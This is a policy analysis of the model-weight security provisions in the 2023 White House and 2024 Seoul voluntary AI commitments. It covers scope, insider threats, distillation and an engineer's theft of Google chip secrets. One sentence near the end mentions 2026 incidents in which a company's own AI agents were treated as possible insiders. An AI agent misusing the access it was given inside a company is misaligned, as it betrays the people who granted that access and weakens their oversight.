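# Security provisions of the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul voluntary AI commitments

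## The two sets of commitments and who signed them

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop their most powerful models. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including the original seven, made a longer set of commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. In both sets, the companies promised to protect "model weights" with "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". Neither text defines model weights or insider threats, or lists the attackers the safeguards should stop.

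### What model weights are

A generative AI model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a very long series of numbers inside the model, called its weights. Developers set these values by training the model on numerous examples, according to the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Customers of a commercial model normally have no access to the weights. They send text through a web page or programming interface to a model running on computers that the developer controls.

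Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research. According to RAND, the thief needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is its structure before training. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

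Stealing a model differs from stealing an ordinary program in degree and partly in kind. Unlike someone who pirates a word processor, someone who steals a model can turn it into something its developer refused to sell, by training it further ("fine-tuning" it) and removing the safeguards for far less than the original training cost. The developer of an online model can watch for misuse and moderate what users do with it, but it has no such control over a stolen copy and cannot recall it. NTIA makes these points about weights that a company publishes on purpose, but they also apply to stolen weights.

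Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. The largest models take up terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice, and RAND points out that most people who use a model at work don't need to read the full weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the heads of employees. A company can't confine that know-how to a few secured servers, as it can with weights. This probably helps explain why a short pledge on security would single out weights, but that focus also makes the pledge narrow, since its wording doesn't cover training data, source code or research ideas.

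The danger was already real when the companies signed. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

### What an insider threat is

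The usual American definition of an insider threat comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal government's civilian cybersecurity agency. *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors, repair workers and former employees. The insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation.

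CISA's definition of an insider threat covers both unintentional and deliberate harm. It includes employees who carelessly lose a storage device, accidentally mistype an email address, or leak secrets out of resentment over a missed promotion. CISA also has a category for collusion, in which an outsider recruits an insider. At an AI company, the definition covers an engineer who copies model weights to an unprotected drive for convenience and one who copies them for a rival in exchange for money.

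CISA has since extended its guidance to AI. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the agency warns in a revised guide that privileged insiders could sabotage a model by poisoning its training data or altering its parameters. The 2023 White House text was aimed at theft and leaks instead, and the stated purpose of its storage rule is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

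### The White House commitments

The White House and AI companies discussed security before the 2023 commitments were written. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the companies' request, the White House then held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices. The administration's July fact sheet describes these meetings, and the policy archive AGORA reproduces it as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

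Companies joined in three rounds:

- On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- In September 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, whom the White House presented as a second round.
- In July 2024, Apple, whose signature appears in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

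The White House published the full July text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their systems can and cannot do, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. These eight commitments fall under three headings, "Safety", "Security" and "Trust". The two under "Security" are Commitment 3, on protecting model weights, and Commitment 4, on rewarding people who report vulnerabilities.

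Each commitment has a one-sentence title followed by a paragraph of explanation. Most of the substance of Commitment 3 is in the paragraph, which lists three measures, on access, insider detection and storage, and ties the level of protection to what the company gives its own most valuable trade secrets. In the July fact sheet, the administration described the commitment differently, calling weights "the most essential part of an AI system." It also recorded the companies' agreement that weights should be released only when the companies intend it and have considered the security risks.

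The administration issued a revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, for the September signatories. It kept Commitment 3 word for word but rewrote the Scope clause, which sets the models the promises apply to, and added a line recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in AI development. The line suited the new group, some of whose members were better known for software or data services than for training frontier models. Even so, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give extra cybersecurity around weights as an example of a commitment that seems inappropriate for some signatories, because those companies largely do not develop models.

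### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments brokered the Seoul commitments and announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, but the commitments are the companies' own. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen first signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: all seven companies from July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM from the September round. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute.

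This group was more international than the one the White House had assembled. Naver and Samsung are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company. On 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, the British government added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. This brought the total to twenty organisations, all of which appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the same twenty kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

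The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is structured differently from the American one. It opens with a promise to publish a "safety framework", a company policy on severe risks, before the Paris summit. The companies then affirm that they will implement "current best practices". A list of eight items follows, which are the White House titles in the same order, lightly edited. The British press release refers to the American text in general terms, including the "US Voluntary Commitments" among the agreements on which Seoul builds.

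The new material is in the three "outcomes" that follow, which the drafters divided into eight numbered paragraphs:

- Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V) concerns managing risk. Companies will assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case they will not develop or deploy the model at all. They will also keep investing in their ability to do all this.
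- Outcome 2 (paragraph VI) concerns accountability inside the company, including who has responsibility and whether they have the resources for it.
- Outcome 3 (paragraphs VII and VIII) concerns openness towards governments and the public.

### Who signed which text

Counting the later additions, twenty-six companies signed at least one of the two texts.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia (Seoul from 2025), OpenAI |
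| White House only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only | 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |

The last row matters most for the security promise, because any commitment its ten companies made about model weights appears only in the Seoul wording. The row includes xAI, an American developer of frontier models that never joined the White House list, and all the signatories based in Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

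### The security wording compared

| Subject | White House, Commitment 3 | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | The same words, in the list of best practices |
| How to regard the weights | As "core intellectual property for their business" | Nothing |
| Access | Only for "those whose job function requires it" | Nothing |
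| Insiders | "a robust insider threat detection program" | Nothing beyond the main promise |
| Storage | "an appropriately secure environment" | Nothing |
| Severe risks | Nothing | "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" (paragraph III) |

The Seoul commitments reuse the title of the White House's Commitment 3 but omit its explanatory paragraph. A company that signed only in Seoul therefore promised to invest in safeguards against insiders, but did not explicitly promise to run a detection programme or to restrict access by job function. Both measures are standard advice, so "current best practices" could be read to include them. (RAND's urgent recommendations in 2024 included insider threat programmes and fewer people with access to the weights.) That reading is possible but a little strained, because the phrase introduces and describes the eight items in the sentence and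 doesn't obviously add a ninth.

Paragraph III partly fills the gap. In it, companies commit to set out how they will identify and apply measures that keep risks within their thresholds, and security controls for unreleased weights are one of two examples. Paragraph III alone commits them only to explain these measures, but paragraph VI commits them to act, because in it they undertake to adhere to everything in paragraphs I to V. The reason for protecting the weights has changed too. Commitment 3 sets a commercial standard, the care that a company already takes of its trade secrets. Paragraph III bases the standard on the harm that the model could do, so a company would need stronger security as its models became more dangerous, even if their commercial value stayed the same. Paragraph III does not use the word "proprietary" or mention insiders.

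Both standards apply to the ten companies in the first row of the signatory table. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, committed to the specific measures in the White House text and the risk-based controls in the Seoul text for any model within the scope of both.

### Voluntary promises without penalties

Both texts describe the commitments as voluntary, and neither contains a penalty for breaking them. The White House's July text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and says that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British press release but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

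The White House also did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues treat this as a basic flaw, because the companies made their promises in public but no mechanism existed to monitor what they did or inform the public about it. Seoul is somewhat better, because paragraph VII commits the companies to public transparency about implementation. The same paragraph exempts disclosures that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Details of how a company guards its weights could easily qualify on both grounds. If they do, the company should still share them with "trusted actors", including its home government, though only "as appropriate".

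## Which model weights were covered

Each text has a Scope clause that limits its commitments to powerful models. Within that scope, the security commitment covers only weights that are "unreleased" or "proprietary and unreleased".

### The three scope clauses

The clause in the July 2023 White House text applies to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A note in brackets gives the example of a model more powerful than all "currently released models" and names five: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. These five were not covered, because the clause applies only to models more powerful than them. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, pointed out that the commitments therefore did nothing about misuse of the models people already had.

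In September 2023 the White House changed the point of comparison for each company from the industry frontier to "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces, apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

None of the three clauses sets a test for how powerful a model must be, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing used in training, so each company has to judge which of its models are covered. The word "overall" in the White House clauses does suggest that a model that beats GPT-4 only at programming would not qualify.

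### What "current" means in the July clause

If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4 and the other models on the list form a permanent baseline, and almost every flagship model the companies have trained since is in scope. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* seems to read the clause roughly this way, since it describes the commitments as applying only to "the next generation" of models. The drawback of this reading is that it covers more and more models over time. By late 2026, small, cheap models also outperform GPT-4, and few people would call them frontier models.

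If "current" refers to the date on which someone asks whether a model is in scope, the model must beat everything that any company has already released. A company whose new models always trail the leader's last release would never have a model in scope. Even the leader's model drops out of scope on launch day, when it becomes one of the "currently released models". A rival's launch could also push an unfinished model out of scope, though its weights would be just as useful to a thief as before.

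There is some support for reading "frontier" as a limit that moves over time. The word normally has that sense, and the companies were using similar language elsewhere that month. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, the forum tied its definition of a frontier model to "the most advanced existing models". A definition limited to the models of 2023 would be of little use to a permanent body.

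But the moving reading would weaken the other commitments, because the same Scope clause governs the promises to test new models before release and to publish reports on them. A company in second place could release its best model yet without having promised to do either, which is hard to reconcile with a document about making products safe before the public gets them. The list of named models also looks like an attempt to fix a baseline, although it is only an example. The fixed reading is probably better, but a company that preferred the moving one could point to the word "frontier".

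For indicators that concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues assessed each company's flagship as of 31 December 2024, because the July text names several flagships and the September text refers to each company's most advanced model. They acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

### How the later clauses changed the test

Under the September clause, whether a model is covered no longer depends on which company is ahead. "Current" is still ambiguous, but this matters less, because each new flagship that improves on the company's last one is in scope even if the baseline moves. The clause compares a model with those the company has "produced", which includes unreleased models. On a literal reading, a new model would itself become the company's most advanced as soon as training ended, and would leave the scope just when its finished weights could be stolen. Nobody can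 have intended that, so the comparison must be with the company's earlier models.

The September clause also covers weak models if they are better than the company's previous ones. This may be why the White House added to the introduction that risk management under each commitment is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system". A company with weak models could cite that line to justify limited protection. The September text does not mention the seven July signatories, so their clause presumably did not change.

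The Seoul definition comes from the UK government's *Frontier AI*, written for the first AI summit in 2023, which defined frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". The Seoul version keeps almost all of that wording but drops "today's", which suggests that the bar was meant to rise with the field. A second-place company's model is more likely to be covered under this definition than under a July clause whose baseline also rises, because it only has to match the most advanced models. The Seoul definition excludes pure image generators because it requires a model to handle a wide variety of tasks, whereas the July clause has a separate baseline for images.

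A hypothetical example shows how far the clauses differ. Suppose a single number could measure a model's overall power, and the best model on the market in July 2023 scored 50. Some years later, three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each sell a flagship model and have a stronger one that they have not yet released to anyone.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship on sale | 90 | 75 | 30 |
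| New unreleased model | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| **Is the new model in scope?** | | | |
| July clause, "current" fixed at July 2023 (must beat 50) | Yes | Yes | No |
| July clause, "current" moving (must beat 90) | Yes | No | No |
| September clause (must beat the company's own flagship) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul clause (must match or beat 90) | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Alder's new model is covered in every case. Birch's model ties with the best one on the market, so it meets the Seoul definition, but it does not meet the July clause if that clause's threshold moves with the market. If Birch's model scored 85 instead, whether Seoul covered it would depend on how close a model must come to count as a match. The Seoul definition is also not limited to released models. If "the most advanced models" included Alder's unreleased model, which Birch might not know existed, Seoul would not cover Birch's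 model.

Under the fixed July reading, the flagships already on sale, Alder's 90 and Birch's 75, are also powerful enough to be in scope. Whether the companies promised to protect these models' weights depends on what "unreleased" means.

### "Proprietary" and "unreleased"

The title of Commitment 3 refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but the paragraph beneath it omits "proprietary" and refers to "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope". The Seoul text has the same mismatch. Its list of best practices refers to "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but paragraph III refers only to "unreleased" ones.

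The phrase "proprietary and unreleased" in the title could mean weights that are both, or it could mean two groups of weights, as "young and old customers" means two groups of people. If it means two groups, the title covers any weights that a company keeps to itself, whether or not it sells access to the model. The paragraph's measures on access, insiders and storage would still apply only to unreleased weights.

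The words "in scope" also appear only in the paragraph, which reads most naturally as an explanation of the title. Someone could still argue from the title alone that companies promised to invest in protecting all their proprietary weights, however weak the model, because the Scope clause applies "where commitments mention particular models" and the title mentions none.

### A closed model sold through an online service

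It is hard to say whether a company has "released" a model that customers can use but cannot download. This hard case matters most because a thief gains as much from the weights of a model on sale as from those of a model in testing.

In ordinary usage, a model can be "released" without its weights being published. The July Scope clause describes GPT-4 and Claude 2 as "released", though neither company had published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts access through a programming interface alone as "model release". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses "unreleased models" only for those available exclusively or almost exclusively to the developer.

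If Commitment 3 follows that usage, its protection ends at launch. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The commitment would cover a later model with the same history for those six months, but not afterward, while the company was selling access to it.

But Commitment 3 concerns weights, and a company can release a model without releasing its weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), published a few months before the White House announcement, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Users can obtain the weights only at the last two levels.

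The rest of Commitment 3 fits this narrower sense of release. The "unsanctioned release" that its storage rule guards against must mean that the weights get out, and the July fact sheet in AGORA likewise refers to the release of weights, not of models. "Unreleased" weights should then be weights that the company has not let out. On this reading, a closed model stays protected for as long as the company keeps its weights, however many people use it. Grammatically, "unreleased model weights" could mean either the unreleased weights of a model or the weights of an unreleased model, but the purpose of the commitment clearly favours the first meaning.

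It also avoids the hard question of whether a model in limited launch counts as released. In 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model in preview to roughly 50 companies, and the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. If those customers never receive the model's weights, the weights are clearly still unreleased.

### Weights meant for open release

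Meta signed the commitments while arguing that companies should make powerful models freely available. The weights of a future model in Meta's open Llama family are unreleased until Meta publishes them. Meta's plan to give them away does not exempt them, because the paragraph of Commitment 3 does not contain the word "proprietary". If the model is powerful enough to be in scope, Meta has promised to treat its weights as core intellectual property until it releases them.

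The protection ends when a company releases the weights, and the text sets almost no conditions on when a company may do this. The fact sheet's phrase "only when intended" rules out accidents and theft, and the company must have considered the security risks, but neither document specifies what it should conclude from them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, counted this among the most notable omissions and concluded that open release remained an unsettled question for the seven companies. When Kahn asked Meta how the pledge fitted its policy, a spokesperson defended open release as a way to share AI's benefits and let many people find flaws. Kahn expected the company to argue that it would have considered the risks before any future release, an argument the text supports.

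For open developers, the promise has some force in the period before release. In 2022, Stability AI, which signed in September 2023, offered access to a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to Solaiman. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, allegedly through one of the research partners to whom Meta had given the weights. This case is harder to classify because Meta had released the weights to only some people. Solaiman regards such selective access to downloadable models as unreliable, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer can't fully monitor them.

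The companies promised to invest in safeguards and adopt certain measures, and a leak can happen even if they do both. Another leak like LLaMA's would be evidence of a breach, perhaps good evidence, but the model would also have to be powerful enough to fall within the Scope clause. Kahn's claim that such a leak "would clearly violate the pledge" is therefore too strong.

Washington's later voluntary scheme has not settled whether open models are covered. In August 2026, the Trump administration finalised a framework for reviewing new models but did not plan to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* cites a leaked detail that the framework does not cover open-weight models. Companies that work with such models were unsure whether they could submit them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

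### Companies without a frontier model, and weights on someone else's machines

If a signatory's models are all weaker than GPT-4 and its 2023 peers, the July and Seoul clauses cover none of them. The September clause still covers each new model that beats the signatory's own previous best, like Cedar in the table. A signatory that trains no models has no previous best, so the September clause has no baseline. This wording is part of the mismatch that Wang and colleagues criticised.

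Such a company probably does not have to protect another developer's weights. Taken literally, the September clause does not require that the signatory built the more powerful model. But under Commitment 3, companies are to treat weights as core intellectual property "for their business". That would be an odd way to describe a customer's or supplier's property, so the commitment makes better sense as a promise about a company's own weights.

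The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers train on their own computers and others rent them from specialised providers. Copying weights to a provider's data centre does not release them in the sense of making them available for download, and the storage rule applies to "storing and working with the weights" regardless of who owns the building. The developer therefore still has to ensure that the environment is secure and limit access, including by the provider's staff, to people who need the weights for their jobs. In practice, it would have to do this through its contract with the provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both signatories and cloud providers, but their commitments don't clearly cover weights they only host for others.

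### Training code and algorithmic secrets

Solaiman separates the model itself, including its weights, from the components that help someone replicate it, which include the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements that developers collect during training. Commitment 3 applies only to the weights, so it would not cover training code that an engineer took to a rival, although taking the code might break an employment contract and trade secret law.

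Commitment 3 mentions trade secrets only as the standard of care for weights. It seems to assume that companies already guarded their secrets well, and to aim to bring the protection of weights up to the same level. The Seoul text is a little more flexible. Paragraph III gives security for unreleased weights only as an example of a risk mitigation, so a company could include its code and research methods in its safety framework if losing them would create a severe risk, though the paragraph does not require this.

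### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model, which has its own weights, to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only ordinary access to the teacher and enough questions to ask it. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

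NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleges that six Chinese companies did this, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They allegedly extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, using programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hid users' identities, and premium subscriptions shared between teams of developers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

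Even if every allegation is true, these campaigns fall outside Commitment 3. Restricting employees' access to the weights, watching for disloyal insiders and securing the storage would not have stopped any of them. The agencies advise companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with each other. Sharing intelligence is closer to Commitment 2, under which the White House signatories promised to work toward sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards.

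Two of the accused companies, MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), are Seoul signatories, as are the developers of all four American model families. The Seoul security promise does not help the American developers, because the signatories promised to protect weights but did not promise to refrain from learning from a competitor's outputs.

Distillation could still affect how many weights the pledges cover. One interviewee in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that companies would train a large base model and never release it, partly because release "risks distillation", and would instead sell cheaper models distilled from it. The base model's weights would then count as unreleased under any definition of the word.

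## What the companies promised to do, including against insiders

Going by its title, Commitment 3 is only a promise to "invest" in safeguards, which companies could keep just by spending money. Under the firmer paragraph beneath it, companies "will treat" the weights as core intellectual property, which "includes" the measures on access and insiders and "requires" the one on storage. But the paragraph's three sentences contain no numbers or technical standards. They also set no deadlines. According to the White House introduction, the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but a company with no insider programme in July 2023 would have needed time to build one.

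### Weights as "core intellectual property"

Many companies sort information into classes, such as public, internal and secret, with rules for each. Treating weights as core intellectual property would mean putting them in the top class and listing every copy, including backups and the checkpoints saved during training. A dated policy that names weights would be some evidence that a company had done this. Because a company can't guard copies it has forgotten about, a complete inventory would be better evidence.

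Companies protect intellectual property partly with contracts, such as confidentiality agreements. Contracts alone would not satisfy Commitment 3, because companies promised to treat model weights as intellectual property "especially with regards to cybersecurity and insider threat risks".

### Access for "those whose job function requires it"

Security teams call this rule "least privilege" or "need to know". In practice, a team would keep an access list for each model, record why each person is on it, and remove people when they change jobs. The computers holding the weights would log every attempt to read them. For the riskiest actions, such as copying all the weights to another system, the team could require a second person's approval. Commitment 3 does not mention logs or second approvals, but without logs a company would struggle to show that only authorized people had used the weights.

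The rule's strictness depends on what "access" means. RAND suggests copy-resistant interfaces, which let staff use a model without being able to copy its weights. The list of people with access might include most of the company if access means being able to run the model, but only a small team if it means being able to copy the weights. The second meaning fits a commitment about weights better, but the text doesn't limit the number of people in either case.

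The best evidence would be the access lists over time and the requests managers refused. If a company has never refused a request or removed anyone, its list probably includes people who wanted access whether or not they needed it.

### A "robust insider threat detection program"

An insider programme looks for signs that people are misusing access they legitimately have. Software flags unusual behaviour, such as an employee who downloads far more than colleagues, opens files unrelated to their project, or uploads data to a personal account. Analysts then check the alerts against other information, such as travel, logins and resignations.

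The safeguards against insiders are among the more demanding parts of Commitment 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for research know-how and introduce insider-threat programmes only at the third. They consider the first two levels basic hygiene and think an ordinary company could probably reach the third, but the fourth and fifth involve measures such as isolated facilities and government-standard vetting of staff.

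The companies promised to detect insider threats, which is different from preventing them. If a company discovers after a week that an employee has taken documents, it may still recover them before a rival can use them. If the employee has taken model weights, a week may be too late, because anyone who receives a copy can run the model immediately. To protect weights, a programme has to detect copying while it is happening or work alongside a system that blocks large transfers.

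A written policy would be weak evidence that an insider-threat programme worked. Stronger evidence would be how long the company usually takes to notice a suspicious transfer, or the result of a test in which it asked a trusted employee to try to smuggle out a dummy file.

### An "appropriately secure environment"

The storage rule covers "storing and working with the weights", so a company that locks up the master copy still can't let researchers keep working copies on their laptops. A security team would normally put the weights on isolated servers, encrypt them, and limit how much data can leave. The limit is effective because the files are so large. If a company let only one gigabyte a day leave the servers, an insider would need 1,000 days to remove a one-terabyte model. Evidence of compliance could include the settings of these limits and reports from specialists the company hired to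 try to break in.

RAND points out that commercial models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A company can isolate a model still in testing much more completely, so the "appropriately secure" environment may differ for each.

The rule targets "unsanctioned release", so it does not clearly cover an employee who secretly uses a model inside the company's own systems or alters its weights without removing them. The G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued later in 2023, addresses part of this gap. It repeats much of Commitment 3 almost word for word, but its storage rule also covers "the risk of unauthorized access". The code adds physical security and regular reviews of security measures, and it suggests protecting algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights.

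### A standard that depends on the company

Commitment 3 sets a relative standard of protection. A company's insider programme must be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". It is unclear whether this phrase also applies to the limits on access, but this hardly matters because the duty to treat weights as core intellectual property sets much the same standard for all three measures.

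Suppose one company keeps its most valuable secrets on monitored servers that 20 people can use, and another keeps them in a shared folder that 2,000 people can open. Both meet the standard if they give their model weights the same protection as their other secrets, so the second company can comply without improving its weak security.

The comparison is circular for a start-up whose weights are the most valuable thing it owns, because the standard amounts to protecting the weights as well as the company already does. Google, by contrast, can compare its weights with other assets, such as its chip designs.

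The standard has two minimum requirements, neither very demanding. The programme has to be "robust", so a token effort would not be enough, but the text has no test for robustness. American law also recognises a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that took no precautions would have no trade secrets to use as a comparison. However, precautions that satisfy a court may not stop a determined thief.

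The relative standard did have advantages. The July signatories ranged from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to the start-up Inflection, and a detailed rule written for one might not have worked for another. Security staff and lawyers already knew how to protect trade secrets, so they could extend those procedures to weights without waiting for a new technical standard. Companies also had to match the protection they gave their "most valuable" secrets, and if they later improved that protection, they would have to do the same for their weights. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), called the commitments "often broadly worded" but considered them the administration's most serious step yet towards regulating AI. Broad wording probably made it easier for all seven companies to sign.

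These are good reasons to include a relative standard, but not to leave out a minimum. The G7 code keeps the comparison with trade secrets and also calls for cybersecurity "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". It is also voluntary and meant for universities and public bodies as well as companies, so the White House could have referred to risk without writing a rule that only large companies could follow. The word "appropriately" in the storage rule may mean appropriate to the risk, but a company could just as easily take it to mean "appropriate for a trade secret".

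### Kinds of insider

Commitment 3 does not distinguish between insiders, but the measures that work against one may do little against another.

| Who causes the harm | Example | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| A careless employee | Leaves a storage folder open to the internet by mistake | Systems that prevent weights from leaving the secure environment |
| A disgruntled employee | Publishes the weights after a dispute with a manager | Prompt removal of access, and closer monitoring when someone resigns |
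| A bribed employee | Copies the weights for a rival in return for money | Second approvals, and alerts about unusual copying |
| A coerced employee | Copies the weights because someone has threatened their family | Second approvals, and a safe way to report threats |
| An employee planted by a state | Takes the job in order to steal, and behaves well for years | Background checks before hiring, and second approvals |
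| An outsider with stolen credentials | Logs in with an employee's password | Two-factor authentication, and alerts about unusual logins |

CISA's definition includes carelessness, though it is the hardest of these to describe as a "threat". The storage rule's aim of preventing "unsanctioned release" also covers accidents as well as theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard employees who accidentally reveal secrets in conversation or at conferences as a major risk that technical controls alone can't deal with. That risk is much smaller for weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too much to reveal in conversation, and a careless employee would have to expose the file itself.

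An outsider who wants the weights could bribe or coerce an employee, or plant one. The text does not specify whether the companies had to guard against insiders planted by a state. A planted insider is hard to detect by behaviour alone because their job may give them good reasons to use the weights every day. Requiring a second approval helps because a thief must then deceive or recruit a colleague, but it fails if the colleague approves requests without checking them.

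An outsider with a stolen password is not an insider under CISA's definition, because the company never gave that person access. RAND also separates the two to some extent. It identified 38 ways of attacking weights and put the compromise of existing credentials in its own category, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Picking AI's Brain*. The distinction makes little difference for Commitment 3, whose title covers both cybersecurity and insider safeguards. The access rule also helps in either case, because when fewer people have access, there are fewer useful passwords to steal.

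Incidents in 2026 also raised the question of whether a company's own AI agents count as insiders, since they too work inside its systems with access it has given them.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI systems to a personal account. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the trade secrets concerned Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its machines built around purchased chips (GPUs), the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a networking card. Ding did not take model weights, and he did most of the copying before Google signed the White House commitments.

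The case therefore can't show that Google broke Commitment 3. It is still a useful test, because the commitment ties the protection of weights to that of trade secrets, and the indictment describes how Google protected some of its own. (Prosecutors had to prove that Google had taken reasonable measures, so they had an incentive to describe its security favourably.) On paper, Google had a version of all three measures:

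- It restricted the files to employees whose duties related to the subject.
- It logged employees' activity on its network, including uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and monitored certain transfers with a data loss prevention system. Software and analysts also compared badge scans with login addresses. If an employee appeared to be in two places at once, the system produced an "Impossible Location Signal".
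- It required every device to identify itself before connecting to the network, made staff use two-factor authentication, and automatically limited the access of employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

Ding uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those to his personal account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded another company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company he founded.

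On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. This time Google noticed, and an investigator spoke to him within six days. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

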